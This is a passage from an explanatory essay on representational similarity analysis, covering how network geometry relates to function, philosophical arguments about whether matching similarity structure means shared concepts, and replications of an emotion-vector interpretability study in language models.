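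At φ = 0 the units prefer east, north, west and south. A stimulus due east activates only the first unit and one due north only the second, so their vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their similarity, measured by the inner product, is 0. At φ = 45° the units prefer the diagonals. East and north now each activate two units at 0.71, and they have the north-east unit in common, so their similarity is 0.71², or 0.5. For any φ from 0° to 90°,

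$$h(\text{east})\cdot h(\text{north})=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi.$$

A later layer can recover the direction perfectly at every φ. Units that face opposite ways are never active together, so subtracting one's activity from the other's gives the stimulus's signed coordinate along their axis. The two pairs give coordinates along two perpendicular axes, which determine the direction. When the axes rotate, the later layer's weights only need to rotate by the same angle.

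Turning the preferred directions changes the similarities because the units can't have negative activity. If they could, the turn would rotate the activity vectors, but cutting off the negative values bends the circle of activity differently at each φ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the full similarity matrix stays the same only if the change rotates or reflects the activity vectors.

How much this affects an RSA score depends on the stimuli. With only east, north, west and south, networks at 10° and 45° correlate perfectly, because in both, all neighbouring directions are equally similar and opposite directions have a similarity of 0. With the four diagonals added, networks at 0° and 45° have a correlation of only 0.66.

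The two networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, such as reporting the direction. A later layer might have to separate the four main compass points from the four diagonals. At φ = 0, the units' total activity is 1 for the compass points and 1.41 for the diagonals, so a threshold on the total separates them. At φ = 22.5°, the total is 1.31 for all eight directions, and no linear readout can separate the two groups. The difference in geometry therefore changes what the next layer could easily compute, but it matters only if the network needs to make this distinction.

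The effect shrinks quickly as units are added, provided each still responds to half the circle. The similarity of two directions 90° apart then varies by 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. If the units respond to narrower ranges, the effect can stay large even with many units. Training can also undo the benefit of extra units. In some simulations 15 units collapsed onto four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

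Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on a handwritten Japanese character rotated to 180 different angles. The hidden units came to prefer different angles, which together roughly covered the circle. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between a network's representations of two images 25° apart correlated with where its preferred angles happened to fall (0.76), but its reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA between two networks fell as the placement of their preferred angles differed more (a correlation of −0.91). This correlation measures how consistently CKA fell, not how far, and the experiment used only one character.

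They also found that similarities among rotated images varied with the starting angle in three standard vision models. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, since these models may need to represent an object's orientation.

### Which solutions fix the geometry

The problem can arise without rotational symmetry. In the earlier toy model of animals and tools, tripling one unit's values destroyed the match with people. If the next layer divides its weights from that unit by three, the network's output doesn't change.

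Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every case of this kind for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input x by one table of weights, W<sub>1</sub>, to get the hidden activity, and by a second, W<sub>2</sub>, to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x,$$

so the network can transform its hidden layer by Q and undo the change in the next step. Unless Q is a rotation or reflection, this generally changes the hidden similarities.

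Braun and colleagues group the networks that reach the lowest possible training error by what else they minimise, with size measured as a sum of squares.

| What the network also minimises | Similarities in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Free to vary |
| Size of the overall input–output map | Free to vary |
| Size of the hidden activity plus the output weights | Fixed by the training data |
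| Size of the input weights plus the output weights | Fixed by the training data |

For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they found a solution of the first kind in which the hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant. The last two kinds rule this out because stretching increases the total size of the weights. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, multiplying the first by a and dividing the second by a makes the sum of their squares a² + 1/a², which is smallest when a is 1. Rotation doesn't change this sum, so it remains possible, but it doesn't affect RSA.

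They then let networks drift at random among solutions that compute the same function and tracked the RSA scores between them. The score stayed constant if both networks were of the fixed kinds, but if either was of a free kind, it fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. Even a network of one fixed kind could match a network of the other imperfectly while computing the same function, because their similarity matrices differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Predicting one hidden layer from another by regression was no more reliable, because the result depended mainly on the kinds of solution involved.

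Whether real networks have a fixed geometry therefore depends on what training or evolution favours. Robustness to noise in the weights is enough to fix the geometry, and it selects the third kind in the table. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs is enough. For example, tripling a unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weight by three makes a small error in that weight three times as damaging. Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may have similar representations partly because both need robustness to weight noise. If so, a match would be evidence of a shared constraint as well as a shared function.

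Nonlinear networks can also have different internal geometry but the same output. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. Other changes, such as adding units with no outgoing weights, altered the similarities between hidden representations but left the output exactly the same.

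These networks show what is possible, but not what ordinary training produces. The digit network started from small weights, and its representational similarities reflected the digit classes before it was rearranged. Many networks also train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes them towards the fourth kind of solution. But the proofs only cover networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, so they can't establish that the geometry of a large language model is fixed.

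### The same geometry with a different function

In the toy model, a later layer that reads only the first hidden unit separates animals from tools, while one that reads only the second groups dog with hammer and wolf with saw. The two networks sort the items differently even though their hidden layers are identical and have an RSA score of 1. Braun and colleagues point out that a network can also learn a new function by changing only its later layers.

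Some of the information in a layer may also have no effect on the output. Two networks that share a feature accounting for much of the variance will look alike even if later layers ignore that feature. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* therefore tests similarity measures by ablation, disabling groups of units and observing whether performance changes. Matching geometry can also hide a difference in earlier processing, as it did for the classifiers that relied on a single pixel.

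Comparing several layers helps, because networks that compute different functions must differ at the output. But a table of human similarity judgements has no layers. It records only the output of the steps people use to compare two things, so a match with a model's activations doesn't show what those steps are.

### What a score implies about decoding

Geometry constrains what later layers can read out. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove that several popular similarity scores measure agreement between linear readouts. The paper opens with an earlier finding that seems to conflict with this constraint, that recurrent networks of different designs solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry.

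Suppose a researcher gives every item a random target number. For each system she finds the linear readout that best fits the targets, with a penalty on large weights. If X and Y are the two tables of centred activity and w* and v* are the readout weights, the agreement between the outputs, averaged over random targets and normalised, is exactly linear CKA:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*,Xw^*\rangle\,\mathbb{E}\langle Yv^*,Yv^*\rangle}}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$$

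The penalty explains why high-variance dimensions dominate CKA, since a readout can use them with small weights. Penalising the size of the output instead gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two systems whose values correlate most, regardless of how much variance those directions have.

The result also explains why unrelated random vectors can have a high CKA. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred items, a readout can reproduce almost any set of targets, so the outputs from both systems resemble the targets and therefore each other. The outputs may not agree on new items.

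An average over random targets can also hide failure on a particular task. In the earlier example of two systems with one shared dimension and 19 private ones, CKA was 0.81, but a readout from B could not recover any of A's private features. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst cases as well as the average, and suggest choosing specific targets when there is a hypothesis to test.

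Procrustes distance is the mismatch left between two systems' representations after the best rotation. A small distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse holds only when the difference between the systems is concentrated in a few dimensions.

### Which measures follow behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* proposes that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and not to other changes. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested a version of this with 19 vision models and 17 sets of images, including silhouettes, sketches and pictures with misleading textures. They trained a linear readout on each model's activity to name the object, then compared the models' answers and errors. For each measure, they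 checked whether pairs of models it rated as similar also behaved alike.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear regression | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

Measures that preserve the overall geometry did best. Regression did badly partly because it is so flexible that it could predict the activity of untrained networks well from that of trained ones.

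The comparison included untrained networks, which both behaviour and Procrustes distance easily separate from trained ones. Some of the 0.70 may come from that contrast, as it did when Khaous and Wisniewski compared measures on speech models. Bo and colleagues also measured behaviour through linear readouts they had trained themselves. Harvey and colleagues' argument implies that geometry should predict such behaviour, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of readout could change the results.

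A more targeted approach is to compare only the activity that matters to a task. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared two macaques and 43 image networks. For each animal and network, they found the axis of activity that best separated two categories, such as cars and chairs. They measured how far each image lay along that axis and correlated these positions across systems, one category at a time. The average correlation was 0.57 between the two macaques and 0.29 between the macaques and the networks. The first figure is a rough benchmark because it comes from only two animals. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to correlate less with the macaques (r = −0.70). Two systems can therefore sort images into the same categories but place different cars closest to the chairs.

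### Training models on human similarity judgements

All of these comparisons are correlational. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changed the geometry of vision models and measured the effect on their performance.

The researchers first adjusted a large image model with a linear transformation so that it predicted people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. This "teacher" matched people's choices on 61.7% of triplets, close to the ceiling of 66.67%. They then used it to label ten million triplets of ordinary photographs and trained other models to reproduce its outputs, including its uncertainty.

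Broad distinctions changed the most. On a new set of triplets drawn from very different categories, agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. In one model, lizards had been close to plants and fruits with similar textures or colours, and training moved them towards other animals.

The models also generalised better. When they learned each category from a single labelled example, performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved on four tests whose training and test images came from different subtypes of a category, and on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, where the gain was up to 9.5 percentage points.

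This is stronger evidence that geometry matters to function than a correlation between scores, because the researchers deliberately changed the similarities. But some of the gain could have come from the teacher, itself a strong model, rather than from the human judgements. To separate the two, researchers would need to train a student in the same way with a teacher that lacked the human adjustment, then test it on the same tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues did compare an aligned model with an unaligned baseline, and every participant agreed more with the aligned one where the two differed, but that comparison tested similarity judgements, not generalisation. Better generalisation also doesn't mean that the models now classify images by the same steps as people.

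### When a match or a mismatch is informative

Differences in behaviour are the safest starting point for comparing networks. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. The reverse doesn't hold, since the circle and the linear networks behave the same but have different representations.

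If Euclidean distances in two systems matched perfectly over all possible inputs, their vectors would differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection, so any linear readout from one system would have an equivalent in the other. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a related result, that two representations containing exactly the same information about the input are equally useful for every task whose answer depends only on the input. These results concern what later layers could compute rather than what they actually compute, and a correlation of 0.7 on a few hundred items doesn't guarantee either kind of equivalence.

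A geometric mismatch is evidence of different computation only if networks with the same function normally match. A researcher can check this by training several copies of a model from different random starts and comparing their geometry. If copies that behave alike have an RSA score of only 0.6 with each other, a score of 0.5 between one of them and people is weak evidence that the computation differs. If the copies always score above 0.95, training seems to determine the geometry, and a score of 0.5 with people needs an explanation.

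A match supports one account of the computation only if rival accounts predict a lower score and the method can tell the accounts apart. Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan tested the second requirement in work presented in the *Representational Alignment* session at CCN 2025. They fitted 20 models to 4.2 million human odd-one-out choices, generated artificial choices from one of the fitted models, and checked whether that model predicted those choices best. Even with large datasets, the method could systematically select the wrong model. Their fits reweighted each model's dimensions, so the result applies more to flexible comparisons than to ordinary RSA, but the same check would work for any score.

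Other evidence bears on the computation more directly. In the same CCN session, John Morrison and colleagues proposed identifying a network's algorithm by how quickly it learns new tasks, since each algorithm makes some tasks easier to learn than others. Ablation and steering experiments change a network's internal activity and measure the effect on its output. If the distances between items match in two systems, and disturbing the same feature changes their behaviour in the same way, we have much better reason to think they use the feature alike.

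## Whether a shared pattern of similarities amounts to shared concepts

Suppose a model's distances between concepts match people's, and the match holds under every check on the distance measure, the items and the statistics. Whether the model and people then share concepts depends on what a concept is. Matching distances are enough if having the concept of a dog just means placing dogs near wolves and far from hammers, but they would be some evidence, not proof, if having the concept also requires contact with dogs or an ability to reason about them.

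### Meaning as a position in a space

Philosophers argued about this question before RSA existed. In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents things as points in a space of neural activity, and that two concepts are similar in meaning if their points are close together. One of his examples was a space of faces, where each dimension is a feature people notice, such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together.

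Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that two people can have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same to both of them. Churchland was trying to explain sameness of meaning, so he could not assume it. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) shows how much depends on the dimensions. If the weight of the face's owner replaced nose width as a dimension, neighbouring faces in the space would no longer look alike.

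Fodor and Lepore also ask what happens when two people's spaces have different dimensions. Two people might agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them might also believe that rocks are alive. Their concepts of a rock would have the same position on the three dimensions they share. Fodor and Lepore doubt that this makes the concepts similar, and the geometry doesn't determine how much the extra dimension should count.

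By 1998, Churchland had stopped relying on the dimensions because of an experiment that compared networks without matching their dimensions. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes Churchland's new formula, in which a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

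### Colour networks with different inputs

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compare to the sense organs of different species. The first code represented the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals. The second represented each intensity as eight binary digits, and the third spread it over five units. The fourth was only the sample's serial number in the dataset, where the samples were grouped by colour. They then compared the networks by correlating the distances between samples in their three-unit hidden layers.

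Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used the decimal, binary and five-unit codes were above 0.8, and those between these networks and the ones that received serial numbers were somewhat lower. In another experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with networks of other sizes. However, the correlation between networks with decimal inputs and networks with serial numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

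Three of the codes were more alike than they look. Before any training, the distances between samples in the decimal code had a correlation of nearly 1 with those in the five-unit code, and both had a correlation of about 0.6 with those in the binary code. Only the serial numbers were very different from the other codes, and they gave the weakest agreement. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which pushes any network towards five clusters, and shared clusters alone can produce a high score. Still, a fuller version of the study in 2000 found high similarity between all the networks with at least three hidden units, using a measure based only on the order of the distances.

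The experiment shows that researchers can compare networks whose units don't correspond. Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and they think Churchland instead explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates the difference with two people who place dogs at the same point, low on one dimension and medium on another. The dimensions are size and speed for one person, and usefulness and furriness for the other.

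Shea replies that Fodor and Lepore's objection treats every hidden unit as a dimension of meaning. On his account, the clusters carry the content, and each represents whatever property its samples share that helps to explain the network's output. Matching distances are then good evidence of shared content, but only because Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that gave the same answers to the same samples. Networks can also share content without matching distances. Two networks could each have a cluster for red and a cluster for blue but place them different distances apart, so the networks with a correlation of 0.3 might share all five colour concepts.

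### From similarities to concepts, step by step

The argument that a high RSA score shows shared concepts needs four premises:

1. The distances between items in the model match the distances in people.
2. The researcher has paired the right items, so that the model's vector for "dog" goes with people's judgements about dogs.
3. Items that are close together in a system are similar for that system, and not just for the researcher who measures them.
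4. A concept's content is its place in the system's pattern of similarities.

It follows that the paired items have the same content.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Edelman, a vision scientist, put a related idea in the title of a 1998 article, "Representation is representation of similarities". He proposed that the visual system represents a shape by how similar it is to several reference shapes. But he wanted the similarities in the mind to match those between shapes in the world. RSA usually compares two minds, or a mind and a model, which can match each other even when both misrepresent the world.

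Even the premise that distances match is only approximately true in practice. Fodor and Lepore argue that similar meanings can't substitute for identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without, but the tiger is a danger to anyone there. Any two things are similar in some respect, and a single correlation doesn't show which respect that is.

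Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, argue that two people's concepts can correspond without being identical. Suppose John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows that they grow from spores. John's concept of a mushroom still corresponds to Joan's because none of his other concepts plays a role more like hers. Similar concepts don't always correspond, however. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond if his concept of a crocodile resembles hers more.

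### January and July

Distances can match perfectly even when every word is paired with the wrong vector. In the toy model from the first section, dog, wolf, hammer and saw form a rectangle. Swapping the vectors for dog and saw, and those for wolf and hammer, flips the rectangle but leaves all six distances unchanged, so their correlation with the human data is still 0.95.

Twelve equally spaced points on a circle can be rearranged in 24 ways that preserve the distance between every pair. These are 12 rotations (one of which moves nothing) and 12 reflections. If a model spaces the months equally around a circle, rotating it by six places swaps January with July without changing any distance. Every month has two neighbours one step away, two more at two steps, and so on up to the single month opposite. If a month's content were just its place in this pattern, all 12 months would have the same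 content.

A defender of the argument can reply that real concepts are rarely so evenly spaced. Adding concepts also breaks the symmetry. If we place "snow" just outside the circle beside January, only two of the 24 rearrangements still preserve the pattern of similarities: the original and its mirror image through January and July. Adding "harvest" beside September, slightly further out than "snow", leaves only the original.

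However, the best-fitting pairing may be wrong. Suppose a Norwegian places "snow" beside January and "beach" equally close to July, and an Australian does the reverse. Four pairings fit the distances perfectly. Two match the Norwegian's January with the Australian's July, and the other two match January with January but snow with beach. The correct pairing fits worse than any of these, yet the two people mean the same month by "January" and could arrange to meet then.

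In RSA, the researcher prevents mismatches by supplying the correct pairing, usually by giving both systems the same word. The researcher therefore knows which vector represents January from the word, not from the distances between vectors.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has any structure we like if we can choose the relations freely. For example, we could give twelve pieces of cutlery the structure of the calendar by assigning one to each month and defining the distance between two pieces as the distance between their months. Saying that a model has the same structure as human concepts would be equally uninformative if the researcher could choose both the relation and how to pair the model's representations with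 the concepts.

In ordinary RSA, the researcher fixes both the pairing and the relation. "January" is paired with "January", and the relation is, say, the Euclidean distance between activations. This is a good answer to Newman's charge of emptiness, because the claim that the two structures match can then be false, and usually would be for an unrelated system. In the earlier calculation for the months, only 24 of about 479 million pairings matched the calendar perfectly.

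A match is weaker evidence of shared concepts when the researcher has more freedom in how to compare the representations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are concepts, some linear transformation will usually turn its vectors into any others, including the human ones with their labels shuffled. A perfect match after such a transformation is therefore no evidence of shared concepts unless the same transformation also works for new concepts. Trying many distance measures and layers creates the same problem to a lesser degree.

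Specifying the relation as distance between activations also doesn't show that the model uses that distance, even though it is a real property of the network. To support the premise that nearby items are similar for the system, the researcher needs evidence that later layers process them in similar ways.

### Causes in the world

Many philosophers think that the content of a mental state depends on how the state connects to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Fred Dretske's 1981 version of this view, which is based on information rather than causation alone. Roughly, a state represents dogs if it carries information about dogs. Dretske also used the state's function to separate the causes that determine its content from accidental ones, such as a fox seen in bad light.

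Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is the standard argument for a view of this kind. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same internal states, so the RSA score between them is 1. According to Putnam, they still mean different things by "water", because different substances surround them.

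If Putnam is right, a perfect score doesn't guarantee shared concepts, and the example of the Norwegian and the Australian shows that an imperfect one doesn't rule them out. The score is therefore indirect evidence of shared concepts. Two systems that deal with the same things often arrange them similarly, but so can systems that respond to different, confounded features. Dujmović and colleagues object to calling the geometry a representation, because most psychologists and neuroscientists use that word for a relation between inner states and things in the world. A language model trained only on text is connected to dogs through what people have written about them. Causal theorists can disagree about whether that connection is enough, and an RSA score can't resolve the disagreement.

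Churchland's 1998 formula includes causal relations as well as position, and Fodor and Lepore think this makes position unnecessary. If causal links to red things give the representation of red its content, they ask, why shouldn't links to dogs do the same for the representation of dogs? In Shea's account, by contrast, the arrangement of points determines which states count as the same representation, and the points' relation to the samples determines what that representation is about. On this account, an RSA score compares how two systems divide up their activity, and the researcher has to establish the content separately.

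### Inference and action

According to conceptual role semantics, another family of views, a concept's content depends on how a thinker uses it. Someone who has the concept of a dog can conclude from "it's a dog" that it is an animal and may bark, and will act accordingly.

This seems closer to RSA, since both define a concept by its relations to others. But reasoning relies on many kinds of relations. Goldstone and Rogosky describe networks used in computer science in which a dog *is an* animal, *eats* bones and *has* paws. A table of distances replaces all of these with one number per pair. A model could place "dog" exactly as far from "bone" as people do and still classify dogs as a kind of bone. On this view, a high score shows that the model connects the right concepts, roughly as strongly as people do, but tests of its reasoning are needed to show whether it connects them in the right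 way.

Use-based views also face the problem of holism. If every inference helps determine a concept, John's mistake about spores changes his concept of a mushroom, which changes his concepts of soup and forests. No two people would then share any concept. One response is to count only some inferences, but philosophers have not agreed on which. The other is to let people share concepts to a degree, which RSA can express as a number. The natural standard for judging that number is how well people agree with each other, as with a noise ceiling.

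### Matching concepts without labels

The best argument for structure comes from attempts to recover the pairing from the distances alone. Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm, ABSURDIST, takes two tables of distances without labels and tracks a strength for every possible pair of concepts, one from each table. A pair gains strength if its members have similar distances to concepts that are already strongly paired, and loses strength if either member has another strong partner. After thousands of rounds, one set of pairs usually ends up stronger than the alternatives.

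Goldstone and Rogosky tested this by scattering points on a plane, copying them with a little random noise, and having the algorithm match the copies to the originals. At a noise level of 0.3%, it matched every point correctly less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five, and 92% of the time with fifteen. Adding points creates more possible mismatches, but it also gives each point a more distinctive set of distances to the others.

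These are very favourable conditions. Even at 0.6% noise, the two tables of distances would still have a correlation above 0.999, far higher than any reported between a model and people, and the algorithm matched all fifteen points only 17% of the time. (Random guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.)

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, built one set of vectors from a large collection of text and others from the labels attached to photographs and audio clips. Labels that tended to occur together got similar vectors. They then tried up to 10,000 pairings of words with photograph labels at every level of accuracy, from nearly all wrong to nearly all right. For each pairing, they calculated the correlation between the similarities among the words and the similarities among the matched labels. If these similarities carry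 information about which word matches which label, more accurate pairings should have higher correlations.

| Number of concepts | How closely the correlation tracked accuracy (rank correlation) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With 300 concepts, a learner who had read a lot and seen a lot of photographs could in principle match words to kinds of objects without anyone ever naming an object for them. Children might do something similar. Sets of words that children learn early were easier to align than random sets, especially when the sets were small.

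Roads and Love measured how much information is available, but did not build a learner that finds the correct pairing among the roughly 10<sup>614</sup> possible ones for 300 concepts. The best-fitting pairing can also be wrong, since with 59 concepts about 5% of the incorrect pairings they sampled fitted better than the correct one. Using text, images and audio together reduced that share only slightly, although it helped more with ten concepts. The method fails if all concepts are equally similar, because every pairing then fits equally well. It also needs both systems to contain mostly the same concepts. Most of the analysis used labels that people had attached to the photographs, so human concepts had already shaped both systems.

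Even a perfect alignment only transfers reference that one of the systems already has. When words are aligned with photographs, the word "dog" gets linked to dogs because the photographs already are. Aligning two languages that nobody can read would produce a dictionary between them, but nobody would know what either was about. Goldstone and Rogosky express the same reservation about their algorithm, which can match Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's without connecting either concept to actual mushrooms.

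However, a few outside links help a great deal. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave the algorithm one correct pair out of fifteen, its accuracy on the other pairs rose too. In the circle of months, knowing which point is January reduces the 24 possible pairings to two, and knowing February as well leaves one. So a few causal links could fix the reference of a whole system, provided its structure is distinctive enough to determine the remaining pairings.

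The usual permutation test in RSA compares the true pairing with random shuffles, which mispair nearly every item. A researcher can make the test stricter by also exchanging close neighbours, such as dog and wolf, and checking whether the score falls. In Roads and Love's data, exchanging two items from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the correlation by an average of only 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for items from different groups. If many exchanges between close neighbours leave the score unchanged or raise it, the match gives little reason to think that the model tells dogs from wolves as people do.

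## Testing an interpretability claim: emotion concepts in language models

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) that the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an internal vector for each of 171 emotions. They also changed the model's behaviour by adding these vectors to its activations. The main differences among the vectors resemble those psychologists find among human emotions. Other researchers have since looked for the same structure in open-weight models, so there is enough evidence to apply the checks on dimensions, test items and chance to this claim.

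To build the vectors, the researchers had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards (a token is a word or part of a word), at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The vector for emotion e is the average over its own stories minus the average over all emotions:

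$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories have in common, but some vectors still responded to features unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the principal components that explain half the variance in a set of emotionally neutral texts, and removed those components from every vector.

Their main findings held without this last step, but it can matter a lot in other models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. In both models, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. They compared two directions in the smaller model, one from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and the other from negative to positive tweets. Removing the component from that model's vectors raised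 the cosine between the two directions from 0.08 to 0.72.

### What the original study claims

The first principal component of Claude's 171 emotion vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and explains 26% of their variance. The second explains 15% and separates calm and reflective states from angry and playful ones. These look like valence and arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is), which many psychologists treat as the two main dimensions of emotion. Plotting the two components against each other gives a roughly circular layout known as the affective circumplex. Across the 45 words that have human ratings from 1977, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

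In a summary, Sofroniew and colleagues describe "a geometry that mirrors human psychological structure". They are more careful when presenting the correlations, saying that the components reproduce the circumplex "coarsely". They "do not regard these findings as particularly surprising", because a simple embedding model might give a similar structure from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone. They treat the geometry as a "sanity check" that the vectors carry emotional meaning. Their main claim is that the vectors influence what the model does, and they stress that this does not imply the model feels anything. Someone who cites the 0.81 correlation as proof that Claude shares people's emotion concepts is claiming more than Sofroniew and colleagues do.

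### Repeating the analysis in other models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same procedure to Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompt. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion and read the stories from both.

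| Study | Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
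| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appears in every row, but the arousal correlation depends on which model wrote the stories. Both of the smaller models had a much higher arousal correlation on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's, so the difference probably comes from the texts rather than from whether a model is reading its own writing.

The correlations from van der Ben and colleagues are also the highest across 31 or 40 layers, and this selection matters most when the correlations are low. If their lexicon rates about 160 of the 171 words, as a later edition does, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, the highest of 40 independent layers would then reach about 0.19 with no real relationship. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual chance maximum is lower, but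 the arousal correlations of 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's stories are still hard to tell from chance.

Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 for arousal is also fragile because it depends on which emotions are used to fit the principal components. The 0.67 comes from fitting them to all 171 vectors. When Hollowell refitted them to the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off that component in two of every three draws, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated.

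This also explains a result that had seemed to conflict with the original study. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the components of 27 emotion vectors in Llama 3.1-8B with the model's own ratings of the emotion words. One component matched valence at 0.89, but none matched arousal above 0.54.

Principal components are a poor way to look for a dimension that isn't the largest. In Gemma 2, the second and third components explain 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, which is close enough that changing the list of emotions can rotate them into each other. The model may still encode arousal well, but along a direction that mixes the two. Hollowell found some sign of this, because the best combination of the two matched human arousal at 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the second component alone.

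Sun and colleagues raised the arousal correlation to 0.87 by fitting several components at once, which risks overfitting. A plain regression with ten components and 27 emotions would reach a correlation of about 0.6 even on random ratings, though they used a penalised regression, which overfits less. Their test on new words is more informative. Across 44,728 words, the fitted valence direction had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, and the arousal direction only 0.23. They point out that arousal often depends on a situation, which a word on its own doesn't supply.

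### How much of the arrangement the two dimensions cover

The 171 vectors have 14,535 pairwise distances, and the original study did not compare these with human similarity judgements. It compared positions on two axes. Those axes hold 41% of the variance among the vectors, and human ratings account for only part of the differences along them. If the correlations for the 45 rated words held for all 171, valence and arousal would account for

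$$0.81^2\times 0.26+0.66^2\times 0.15\approx 0.24$$

of the total variance through these two components. The other three quarters could have any arrangement without changing either correlation.

The gap is even larger in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026). Choi and Weber gave two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, Reddit comments that people had labelled with an emotion. They measured the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the model's activations to tell them apart. They then drew a two-dimensional map from these distances and rotated and scaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal. The map fitted better than chance at most layers.

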